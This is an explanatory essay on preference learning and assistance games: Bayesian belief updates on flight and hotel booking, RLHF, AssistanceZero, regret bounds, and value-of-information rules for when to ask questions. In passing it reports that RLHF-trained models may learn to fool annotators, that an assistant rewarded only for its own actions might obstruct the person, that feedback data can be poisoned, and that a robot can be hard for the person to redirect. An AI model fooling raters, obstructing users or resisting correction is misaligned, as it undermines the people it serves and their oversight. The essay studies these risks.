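# Learning What People Want During a Task or Before Deployment

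## What it means to learn values before or during a task

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that works out what people want from what they choose, say or do, so that a system can act on it. It exists because people can rarely write down what they want as a complete rule. Developers can gather evidence of what people want before a system goes into use, train the system on it, and then leave the system unchanged. Alternatively, the system can keep gathering evidence while it works for someone and change course partway through. Today's chat assistants use some of each approach.

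Suppose a person asks an assistant to book a round-trip flight and a hotel, without saying whether price or comfort matters more. The assistant could meet the request with the cheapest flight, which leaves at six in the morning and has a stop, or with a direct flight at midday that costs twice as much.

Flight booking is a common test case in this research. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) built a version that later work has used. They point out that a request such as "I'd like the JetBlue flight" identifies a flight and also hints at the reasons for the choice. The hint is incomplete because a traveler who names JetBlue may still prefer cheap flights, all else equal, and even people who try to describe everything they want leave the trade-offs ambiguous.

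"Values" here mostly means a user's preferences about a task, which is much narrower than moral values. *Post-mortem-ing My Earliest ML Research Paper, 7 Years Later*, a retrospective on the LessWrong forum, recalls a broader, naive plan from early thinking about AI alignment. The plan was to infer a reward function for human values as a whole from a huge record of human behavior, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximize it. People saw many problems with this at the time. The trip assistant needs to learn far less, roughly how much this traveler would pay to sleep until eight. Moral values and task preferences can still overlap. Someone who refuses short flights because of their emissions has a moral reason, but the assistant can serve that person well by learning to offer the train.

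### Reward function, policy and belief

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. Researchers often write it R, with unknown parameters θ that differ from person to person. For Lin and colleagues, θ is a list of weights, one for each feature of a flight, and a flight's score is the weighted sum of its features. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and cost. A traveler can have a strong or weak preference for high or low values of each, or no preference, which makes 624 possible travelers. Two are enough to show the mechanics, with made-up scores:

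| Flight | Score if price comes first | Score if comfort comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, early, one stop | 10 | 3 |
| Expensive, midday, direct | 2 | 8 |

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. It is separate from the reward function. Two assistants could score flights identically but follow different policies, with one booking at once and the other asking first.

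The assistant does not know which column of the table applies. Its belief is a probability distribution over what the person may want, here a probability for "price first" and one for "comfort first." Qiu and colleagues explain that an ideal assistant keeps the whole distribution rather than committing to the most likely reward function, which could turn out to be wrong in a later round.

The assistant chooses a flight by averaging each flight's score over the possibilities, weighted by its belief in each. With a 50/50 belief, the cheap flight averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 and the direct flight averages 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5, so the assistant offers the cheap one.

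### One rejection, with numbers

The person turns the cheap early flight down. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

P(θ | rejection) ∝ P(rejection | θ) × P(θ)

The last term is the prior, the belief before the rejection. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that a person with those wishes would reject this flight. Rescaling the result so that the probabilities add up to one gives the posterior.

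Suppose a price-first traveler would reject the flight 10% of the time and a comfort-first traveler 80% of the time. Multiplying each by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 for price and 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40 for comfort, which add up to 0.45. One rejection therefore raises the probability that the traveler puts comfort first from 50% to 0.40 / 0.45, or about 89%.

If the same two kinds of flight are on sale for the return leg, the cheap one is now worth about 3.8 and the direct one about 7.3, so the assistant switches to the direct one. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. A second rejection of the same kind would raise the belief to about 98%. If the person instead chose a cheap early flight home, the belief would fall back to 64%.

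An update to the assistant's belief may not change what it does. With these scores, the direct flight becomes the better choice only once the probability of "comfort first" passes about 62%, and a rejection that was nearly as likely from either traveler would leave it below that. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) stress in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* that many different beliefs lead to the same choice. An observer who sees only the bookings therefore cannot infer the belief from them.

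The 10% and 80% have to come from somewhere, namely a model of how people choose. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a widely used one. They treat any human response, whether a comparison, a correction or switching the machine off, as a choice from a set of options in which better options are exponentially more likely:

P(choice | θ) = exp(β × R(choice; θ)) / sum of exp(β × R(option; θ)) over all the options

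The number β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. When β is zero, they choose at random. If we treat rejecting the cheap flight as choosing the direct one, the scores in the table and a β of 0.275 give the 10% and 80% used above. With a very large β, a price-first traveler would never reject the cheap flight, so a single rejection would rule out the hypothesis that the traveler puts price first.

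Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant usually has to guess which options the person had in mind. The traveler may have been comparing the flight with a train, for example. The list of hypotheses can also be wrong. Suppose the traveler cares mainly about price but has to take a child to school that morning. The calculation above doesn't include that possibility, so it still assigns 89% probability to comfort, and the assistant overspends on the flight home. More evidence will help only if the list includes the correct hypothesis.

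The model also assumes that a stable θ exists. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) notes that some behavioral economists doubt this. In their view, "preferences" may be less a fact about what people value than a convenient summary of habits, norms and perceived duties.

Regret is the reward lost compared with a stated benchmark, so it can measure how much an assistant loses by not knowing what the traveler wants. Suppose the traveler does put comfort first, and each rejected offer subtracts one point for the bother. (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, similarly subtract a person's effort from a robot's reward.) An assistant that knew this from the start would book direct flights both ways, for 16 points. The assistant that updates loses a point on the rejected offer, then books direct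 flights both ways and ends with 15, a regret of 1. An assistant that never updates would replace the rejected flight because it has to, then buy the cheap early flight home without checking. It ends with 8 − 1 + 3 = 10, a regret of 6.

Researchers measure regret against different benchmarks, so the benchmark needs to be stated. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, compare a person and an assistant with the best pair of policies the two could have followed in hindsight. That is a harder standard, since a better pair might include a traveler who mentioned comfort at the outset. Regret can also define what it means to learn well. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), the Bayes-optimal learner is the one with the lowest cumulative regret on average across the tasks it may face. A learner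 that is optimal on average can still do badly by chance in individual cases. For example, the assistant misreads the one in ten price-first travelers who reject the cheap flight.

### RLHF as learning before deployment

In learning before deployment, developers fit a reward function or a policy to human data before anyone uses the system, and the system then acts on the result. The standard case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fit language models to human preferences. RLHF starts with a model that can already produce text and, usually, follow instructions. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks the rest of the process into three steps.

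1. Collect comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, say two itineraries for a weekend in Lisbon, and a human annotator marks the better one. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, this step covered about 33,000 prompts.

2. Fit a reward model. This is a second network, often a copy of the first with a different output, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Training adjusts it until the answers that annotators preferred tend to score higher. The usual formula for the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is the choice rule from the trip example, with A and B as the two options.

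3. Train the policy. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model's weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the third step the policy π maximizes

average reward-model score − λ × (distance between π and the starting model)

The second part is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and a larger λ keeps the policy closer to it. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy optimized too strongly for its score will produce high-scoring answers that read badly.

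Lambert says the model this process produces is often the one that users get. Learning before deployment can take more than one pass. Casper and colleagues note that developers repeat the steps in practice, and Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer sequence that developers call post-training.

The trained assistant's preferences are closer to a typical annotator's than to any one traveler's. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) criticizes the common practice of fitting one reward model to all annotators, because it favors the larger groups among them. If most annotators liked cheap itineraries, the assistant will lean toward those. That may be a sensible first guess, but it is a poor final answer for a traveler who wants to sleep in, and none of the three steps involves that traveler. One proposed alternative, the assistance game, does. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw,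 Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a two-player game in which the assistant shares the user's goal but cannot observe it.

### Three meanings of "online"

In machine learning, "online" loosely means learning from data as it arrives. In work on human preferences, it refers to three largely unrelated practices.

| Practice | Whose data | What changes | Who bears the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
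| In-task learning: the system revises its estimate of what the person wants while the task is under way | This user's | The belief; the weights may stay as they are | This user, on this task |
| Live updating: the developer changes a released model's weights using signals from its users | Many users' | The weights, for everyone | Later users, including those who sent no signal |
| Online RLHF: annotators or an automated judge compare the current policy's fresh outputs, and the results feed the next update | Annotators', or a judging model's | The weights, usually before release | Mainly the developer and the annotators; users only if a fault survives to release |

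Bajcsy and colleagues distinguish learning during a task from learning for the next one. In their example, a robot arm carries a coffee mug too high above a table until a person pushes the arm down. Earlier methods could learn from such corrections in order to do better the next time. Bajcsy and colleagues want the robot to keep the mug low for the rest of the same movement. Similarly, the trip assistant would use what it learned from the rejected outbound flight to choose the flight home.

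A single click can be used in more than one of these ways. A traveler who gives an early flight a thumbs-down may get a better return flight within the minute. If the developer also pools such clicks and retrains on them, next month's model may offer slightly later flights to everybody, including students on a tight budget. Casper and colleagues warn that companies under cost pressure may rely on free feedback from their users and end up with data that is biased or deliberately poisoned.

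Online RLHF is the exception, because it doesn't require a user to be present. Its opposite, offline preference learning, trains on a fixed set of comparisons, and the debate between the two is about how fresh the training data should be. If online RLHF worked better, that would not be evidence that an assistant should learn about a traveler during a booking.

### Learning without changing the weights

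A language model can still learn, in one sense, after its weights stop changing, because its output also depends on the text of the conversation so far. After a user writes "no, that's too early", the same weights produce different suggestions. Researchers call this in-context learning.

There is a Bayesian reading of how it works. In *Everything Is Prediction* (2026), the model's training text is a mixture of many hidden "concepts," and predicting the next word amounts to averaging over them:

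P(next word | text so far) = sum over concepts z of P(next word | z) × P(z | text so far)

If z is the kind of traveler, the second factor is the belief from the trip example, which changes with every message. The program doesn't need to contain a list of kinds of traveler. On this account, the developer's training run, finished months earlier, makes it possible for the system to learn from the conversation, so learning during a task can depend on learning before deployment.

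Real language models only partly fit this picture. Reordering the examples in a prompt can change a model's predictions, whereas Bayes' rule gives the same posterior for any order of evidence because multiplication does not depend on order. Models may also start from a crude guess and stay near it. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) observe in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that, without specific training, language models often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. What a model learns from its prompt lasts only as long as that text remains there, so unless the product saves notes about the traveler, the next booking starts from the same initial guess.

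## Why one policy that learns and acts can beat two separate phases

A developer can build an assistant in two parts, one that learns what the person wants and another that acts on it. RLHF divides training this way, with the reward model first and the policy second. A single policy can instead learn what the person wants as part of doing the task. Most of the theory behind this approach comes from the assistance game, the two-player alternative to RLHF.

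### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the game its standard form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The title refers to an older method, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's actions. *Post-mortem-ing My Earliest ML Research Paper, 7 Years Later* describes the game as a response to some problems with the plan to infer human values from recorded behavior.

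Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in the older method. The first, which is easy to fix, is that the robot can adopt people's desires as its own. If it learns by watching people that they want coffee in the morning, it should bring them coffee rather than want coffee for itself. The second is that the method assumes people do the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Making a cup of coffee quickly is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. A person could teach better by explaining the steps and showing the robot where the spare supplies are, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

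The assistance game makes room for this kind of exchange:

1. Chance sets the starting state of the world and the reward parameters θ. The person observes θ, while the robot knows only how likely each value is.
2. The person and the robot both observe the state, and each chooses an action.
3. The two actions produce a reward R(state, person's action, robot's action; θ), which counts for both players. Each player observes what the other did.
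4. The world moves to a new state, and play returns to step 2.

The two players try to maximize the expected total

E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The total includes no bonus for teaching or learning. The person has a reason to teach, and the robot to learn, only because doing so can raise the reward they share.

Planning for two players who know different things is very hard in general, and the standard algorithms take doubly exponential time. The assistance game is easier because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that says what to do for each value of θ. This turns the game into a planning problem for one agent who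 cannot see the whole state, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Its state is the state of the world together with θ. The players can therefore do as well as possible with policies that depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

With three possible actions for the person and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator still has to choose among 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules for the person at every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the solution assumes someone can program both players, which nobody can do with a real person.

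### Paperclips and staples

In their worked example, a person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so someone with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Without the robot, this person would make two staples. Suppose the robot assumes that people make whatever is worth most to them. After seeing two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.25, a strong preference for staples, so it makes 90 of them. The person would have been better off with 50 of each.

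| Person makes | Worth at θ = 0.49 | Robot makes | Worth at θ = 0.49 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 and gets 4.10 more from the robot. The same comparison shows who should do this. One of each leads to a total of 51 for any θ, because a paperclip and a staple together are always worth 1. Two staples lead to 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ). The two totals are equal when

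51 = 92(1 − θ), so θ = 41/92, or about 0.446.

By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.554. A person whose θ is between the two limits should make one of each, whereas a person who ignored the robot would do so only at θ = 0.5.

The gain is small when averaged over everyone. If all values of θ are equally likely, teaching this way adds 25/92, or about 0.27, to an average total of 69. Most people in the example have a clear enough preference that the robot can already infer what to make from their natural choice.

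Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a larger simulation, where a simulated person steered a robot around a grid before the robot took over. When the person only maximized reward, they went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. When they steered in order to teach, they also visited the other good area. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot had lower regret after the teaching demonstrations. The researchers conclude that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate in order to teach, even when the software assumes they don't.

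In both cases, all the teaching happens before the robot starts work. A small extension of the office-supplies example, which is not in the paper, shows what changes if the robot can learn partway through. In this version, every θ is equally likely, and only what the robot makes counts.

- A robot that learns nothing makes 50 of each, for a value of 50. (Ninety of one kind would be worth 45 on average.)
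- A robot that learns beforehand which item the person prefers makes 90 of that kind. The preferred item is worth 0.75 on average, so the expected value is 90 × 0.75 = 67.5.
- A robot that starts without knowing makes half a batch, 25 of each, for a value of 25. The person's reaction shows which kind is better, and the robot makes 45 of that kind with its remaining capacity. The expected value is 25 + 45 × 0.75 = 58.75.

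Teaching the robot beforehand is therefore worth 67.5 − 58.75 = 8.75 more than letting it start and waiting for the person to react. If the person's time and effort in teaching outweigh that gain, the robot should just start. The lesson is worth less if the person reacts earlier, and only 1.75 if they react after a tenth of the batch. These figures assume that the reaction takes no effort and is unambiguous, and that the first items do no harm.

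### Planning around an answer that has not arrived

The robot in the extended example doesn't need foresight. It makes the best batch it can with what it knows and changes course when the person reacts. But a single policy can also choose its first steps because it expects to learn something later. Rohin Shah and colleagues make this argument in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which Shah explained in an interview on TalkRL, a reinforcement learning podcast.

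In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. A robot that had to finish learning before it acted could either guess, and be wrong two times out of three if the fillings were equally likely, or do nothing until Alice came home. The better plan is to make the crust, which is the same for all three pies, then ask Alice which filling she wants when she gets home and add it. This plan works only if the robot takes into account that it will be able to ask her later.

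The second advantage is that the robot can ask only the questions that matter for its work. Shah describes a household robot that at first only learns its owner's reward function. It asks what time the owner likes dinner, then what color the owner would paint the house, then where the owner would prefer to hide if aliens landed. Every answer gives it information about the reward function. To know that the last question can wait, the robot has to consider what it will probably be doing in the coming weeks, and in the two-part design only the acting part does that.

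The robot can also learn from what people do while it is helping them. In another of Shah's examples, the robot is loading the dishwasher and notices someone collecting ingredients for a pie, so it fetches the mixing bowl. A two-part system could watch someone bake from start to finish and then help the next time.

Shah argues that alternating between learning and acting, ten steps of each at a time, doesn't work, though people have often suggested it. The two parts still don't communicate, so while acting, the robot would plan as if it would never learn anything more. It might make the crust, but it would have no reason to stop there and wait for Alice.

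Learning first and acting later is the special case of the assistance game where all the communication happens in the first phase. A single policy can follow that schedule when it is best, so with a correct model of the person and perfect planning, it can never do worse than the two-phase system. Both conditions are hard to meet. Shah says the paper is about whether optimal behavior would be desirable, not how to achieve it in practice.

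The same policy can use information from before the task. Shah points out in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* that people have already arranged the places where robots will work. If a fragile vase is still intact, someone probably wants it that way. A robot that only maximized the preferences it inferred from the room would tend to leave everything as it was. Shah instead treats these inferred preferences as a prior, which the robot updates as it interacts with the person.

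### Assistants that learn on the job

Exact planning is feasible only in small games, because the robot must track every reward function the person might have. Researchers have instead trained neural networks to solve assistance games approximately.

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two networks together, a principal and an assistant, on a five-by-five grid with ten objects of two kinds. Only the principal was given the kind to collect. The pair gained one point for each correct object and lost one for each wrong object, and each game lasted ten steps. The assistant received no reward signal until the game ended, so it had to infer the target from the principal's actions. In one version, the pair also lost 0.4 points each time the principal moved.

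| Who collects | Average score, free movement | Average score, principal's moves cost 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Principal and an assistant without memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Principal and the full assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Principal and an assistant that knows the target | 4.9 | 4.0 |

The most useful comparison is with the assistant without memory, which could not build up evidence during a game. When the principal's moves were penalized, memory raised the score from 2.0 to 3.6, close to the 4.0 of an assistant that knew the target from the start. The principal showed the assistant with memory the target by moving very little, and the assistant then collected most of the points itself.

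The networks also developed a way of asking and answering questions that nobody had programmed. In a small corridor with a single object, each network could see only one cell around it, and the assistant was given the target in half of the games. In the other half, the assistant asked by moving to where the principal could see it. The principal answered by moving until it could see the object, then taking one more step toward it only if the pair should collect it.

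Ten people then took the principal's place, each playing 20 games with an assistant and 20 without. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant picked the wrong kind of object throughout. Excluding those games, the average with the assistant was 4.7, about the same as for two networks that had trained together. So the assistant worked well with people once it had the right target. Woodward and colleagues attribute its mistakes about the target to its having adapted to the habits of its training partner.

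In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues study a much larger problem, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and allows on the order of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, while earlier studies had used fewer than 20 possible goals. Each correct block adds a point and each mistake subtracts one, whether the person or the assistant is responsible.

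PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed to train a useful assistant. Early in training, almost every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to do next to nothing. Even with the best of several modified versions of PPO, the assistant built only 7% of the house. Some of those versions rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to get in the person's way so that it can place the blocks instead.

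AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by simulating many sequences of moves before it picks one. AlphaZero is given the rules and what counts as winning, but an assistant isn't told what the person will do next or which house the person has in mind, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to predict both. When the search simulates an action by the person, the network uses that action to revise its prediction of the house. This lets the assistant take account of what it would learn later, as Shah's argument requires. The network outputs predictions and actions separately, but the assistant uses them together at every step of the task.

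With the same simulated person that Laidlaw and colleagues used to test PPO, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house. The person's share of the work fell from 200 block actions to 158, and the pair finished more of the house. The researchers then compared it with an assistant that imitated an expert human helper, much like the first stage of training a chatbot. This test used a more realistic simulated person:

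| Assistant | Person's block actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people also built a house under four conditions: alone, with each of these two assistants, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than they did alone. Participants were impressed by how it handled corrections. After they broke one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others of the same kind.

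This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant, but it doesn't isolate the effect of learning during the task. The imitator also had a memory of earlier events, so it could have adapted to the person too. The two assistants differed mainly in their training. AssistanceZero was trained by building with a partner whose plan it could not see, while the imitator was trained first on simulated people building alone and then on a few sessions with the expert. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a full RLHF system, partly because it is hard to judge whether one step left is better than one step up.

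### What an efficient algorithm can guarantee

Good results in one game leave open how well an assistant can do in the worst case. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues addressed this at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. In their version, a person and an assistant play many short rounds. In each round, the person learns what is wanted this time and takes an action, the assistant responds, and both see the resulting reward, which lies between 0 and 1. Their measure, assistance regret, is

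α × (reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (reward the players earned)

With α = 1, the players have to match the best pair. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a guarantee for α = 1 − 1/e, which means that over many rounds the players average at least about 63% of what the best pair would have earned, and they may do much better.

The assistant's policy lists one response for each action the person might take. With 20 possible actions and 20 possible responses, there are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, policies. Given a policy, the person picks the action that leads to the best result that day. Adding a response to the list helps less when the existing ones already cover most of what people want. Fast algorithms can use these diminishing returns to find a policy that achieves at least 63% of the best policy's value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm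 can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms could solve a large class of problems that almost all computer scientists believe to be hard. The limit holds even if a single planner controls both players, so better communication would not remove it.

The players also need time to learn each other's habits. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total shortfall over T rounds grows as T^(3/4), which averages 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the person signal a change of policy, the total grows only as √T, which averages 0.01 per round over the same 10,000 rounds. So some preparation before deployment can make learning during the task much faster.

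These results apply to a fairly easy setting, in which the assistant sees the reward after every round and each round starts fresh. In the original game, the assistant sees only the person's actions and the state of the world. The researchers leave long tasks with one fixed preference, such as planning a whole trip, for future work.

### If the model of the person is wrong

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) found a class of games in which exact planning takes little computation, because one action by the person can reveal the goal completely. This works only if the robot correctly interprets why the person chose that action.

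In their example, two blocks stand one on top of the other, and the person and the robot will each add one more. The person wants either an L or a second shape. For the L, the person's block can go on top or at the side, but for the second shape it has to go at the side. Suppose the robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone and chooses at random between equally good moves. Let b be the probability it gives to the second shape at the start. If the person places a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

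new probability of the second shape = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.25, the result is 0.4, so the robot still assigns the L a higher probability and completes it. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants the second shape has no move that prevents this. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning the person cannot redirect it.

The alternative is a robot that assumes the person considers how it will interpret each move. Someone who wanted the L would put the block on top, because that leaves no doubt about the goal. So a block at the side must mean the second shape, whatever the robot believed before.

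The weakness of this approach is that real people may not think about the robot at all. The example's own numbers show how much that matters. Suppose that a quarter of people want the second shape, and that the robot knows this. It then builds the wrong shape this often:

| | Person ignores the robot | Person thinks about how the robot will interpret the move |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes the person acts as if alone | 25% | 25% |
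| Robot assumes the person is signaling | 37.5% | 0% |

The 37.5% comes from the half of the 75% wanting the L who happen to put their block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot of the second kind gives people more control even if its assumption is wrong. That is true here in that anyone who wanted the L could have had it by putting the block on top, but this control is less useful to someone who doesn't know the convention and has only one chance.

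Another response is to base the model of the person on data. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and used the recordings to compare eight simulated people. The two that learned purely by maximizing reward built much faster than real people, predicted people's actions poorly, and produced the worst assistants. Models that only copied the recordings made better predictions but built too slowly. The best assistants came from a model that combined copying people's habits with planning ahead.

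A robot can also allow for people's mistakes. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' grid simulation, regret was lowest when the robot assumed that people were fairly reliable but not perfect. The robot learned nothing from the demonstration if it expected random behavior, and it could not distinguish between reward functions that led to the same best route if it expected perfection.

None of these models covers every kind of person. For example, *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) considers people who are still finding out what they like.

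### Assistance games and deep learning

An assistance game requires a list of possible reward functions, a prior over them, and a model of how people behave under each. Developers of large neural networks usually don't write down any of these. In the TalkRL interview, Shah describes an approach closer to the way deep learning was developing, in which people judge specific things a system does without trying to specify the whole task.

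Shah replies that how a developer trains a system is separate from how the system behaves afterward. Human feedback can produce either a system that learns first and acts later or one that makes the crust and then waits to ask about the filling. On this view, the assistance game describes the behavior to aim for, and developers can use whatever training method produces it. Hadfield-Menell makes a similar point on AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on AI risk. While AI systems stayed in the lab, researchers could adjust them informally until they did what the researchers wanted. In the real world, a developer often has to get the details right the first time, and assistance games are a way to study how to do that.

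The usual RLHF setup for language models does little to encourage this behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that annotators typically compare only single replies. In such a comparison, a clarifying question often looks worse than a confident answer, even if it would have led to a better result three messages later. A model trained on annotators' approval may also learn to fool them.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots on an assistance game instead. The messages would be the actions, and the hidden θ would be a written description of a task, such as planning a weekend in Lisbon for someone who hates early starts. One language model would play the user. Another would read the description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task, so fooling the simulated user would earn nothing. For programming tasks, the judge could be tests that the user cannot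 see, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user had missed.

This proposal still depends on a model of the person. A language model that plays a traveler has access to the whole description and may answer every question in full, however many the assistant asks. An assistant trained with such a partner could learn to ask far more questions than a real traveler would put up with.

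## Deciding whether to ask, act or wait for a correction

A real traveler will answer some questions and lose patience with others, so an assistant needs a way to decide which ones are worth asking. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* set out a method from decision theory, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply it in *Value of Information* to language-model agents that can either ask the user a question or commit to an action.

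### The value of an answer

If the assistant acts at once, the best it can expect is

V(b) = max over actions a of [sum over θ of b(θ) × R(a; θ)]

where b is its current belief. If it asks question q first, each possible answer y changes the belief to b_y by Bayes' rule, and the assistant then chooses the best action for the new belief. It doesn't know the answer beforehand, so it averages over the possibilities. The value of information is the expected improvement:

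VoI(q) = [sum over y of P(y) × V(b_y)] − V(b)

Under this rule, the assistant asks a question q when VoI(q) is greater than c, the burden the question puts on the person. If several questions pass this test, the assistant asks the one whose VoI(q) exceeds c by the most. If none does, it acts.

An assistant with accurate beliefs never expects to lose by hearing a free answer, because it could ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. But the value is often zero. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, a paper first presented in 1991, work this out for a choice between two actions. The better action changes when the probability of some hypothesis passes

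p* = C / (C + B)

where C is what the second action loses if the hypothesis is false and B is what it gains if the hypothesis is true. In the flight example, the direct flight costs a price-first traveler 10 − 2 = 8 points and gains a comfort-first traveler 8 − 3 = 5. So p* is 8/13, the 62% at which the assistant switched flights. A question has no value if every possible answer would leave the belief on the same side of that line.

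### Two hotels, at 70% and 30%

Suppose someone asks the assistant to book "the usual hotel" in Lisbon. The person has stayed at two hotels there. Based on past bookings, there is a 70% chance they mean the one near the office and a 30% chance they mean the one by the beach. Booking the right hotel has a value of 1, and booking the wrong one has a value of −L.

Booking the office hotel now is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−L) = 0.7 − 0.3L on average. After a truthful answer, the assistant always books the right hotel, which is worth 1. The value of the answer is therefore

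1 − (0.7 − 0.3L) = 0.3(1 + L)

and asking pays if it costs less than that. If the wrong hotel is merely useless (L = 0), the question is worth up to 0.3. If the wrong hotel makes the person miss a meeting (L = 9, say), it is worth up to 3. The assistant is 70% sure in both cases, so a rule such as "ask when less than 80% sure" would treat them alike. (If the assistant could also leave the booking to the person, for a reward of 0, the answer would never be worth more than 1, since declining already avoids the loss.)

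Dong and colleagues tested the effect of stakes with two versions of Twenty Questions. In one, the agent had to pick an animal out of 100, for a reward of 1. In the other, it read a real patient's chat with a doctor and had to pick one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. With the same penalty per question, an agent that calculated the value of information kept asking about the disease for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

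Now suppose the person will notice a wrong booking and can change it without a fee. The correction costs k in time and annoyance, and afterward the person has the right hotel. Booking at once is then worth

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − k) = 1 − 0.3k

while asking first is worth 1 − c. Asking pays only if c is less than 0.3k. L has dropped out of the calculation, because nobody ends up staying in the wrong hotel. If answering a question takes as much effort as making a correction, the assistant should always book first, since the person would have to answer the question every time but make a correction only 30% of the time. Asking is better only if a correction takes more than about 3.3 times the effort.

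This depends heavily on the person noticing. If they catch a mistake with probability d, asking pays when c is below

0.3 × [dk + (1 − d)(1 + L)]

With k = 0.1 and L = 9, the limit is 0.03 if the person catches every mistake and about 0.33 if they miss one in ten. A question that would be pointless if the person caught every mistake can be worth asking if there is a small chance they will miss a serious one.

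### Why information gain is a different target

Many systems choose questions by expected information gain instead. This measures uncertainty by the entropy of the belief, in bits:

H(b) = −sum over θ of b(θ) × log₂ b(θ)

The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. The hotel question has an expected gain of 0.88 bits. Asking which of four equally likely airlines the person is flying with has an expected gain of 2 bits, so a system that chose questions about the trip by expected information gain would ask about the airline first, even though the answer is irrelevant to the hotel.

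One fix is to count only information about which action is best, but this can still favor the less useful question. Suppose two rooms in the right hotel differ in value by 0.001, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Asking which room is better gains one bit, more than asking about the hotel. But choosing a room at random loses only 0.0005 on average, while the hotel question is worth 0.6 when L = 1.

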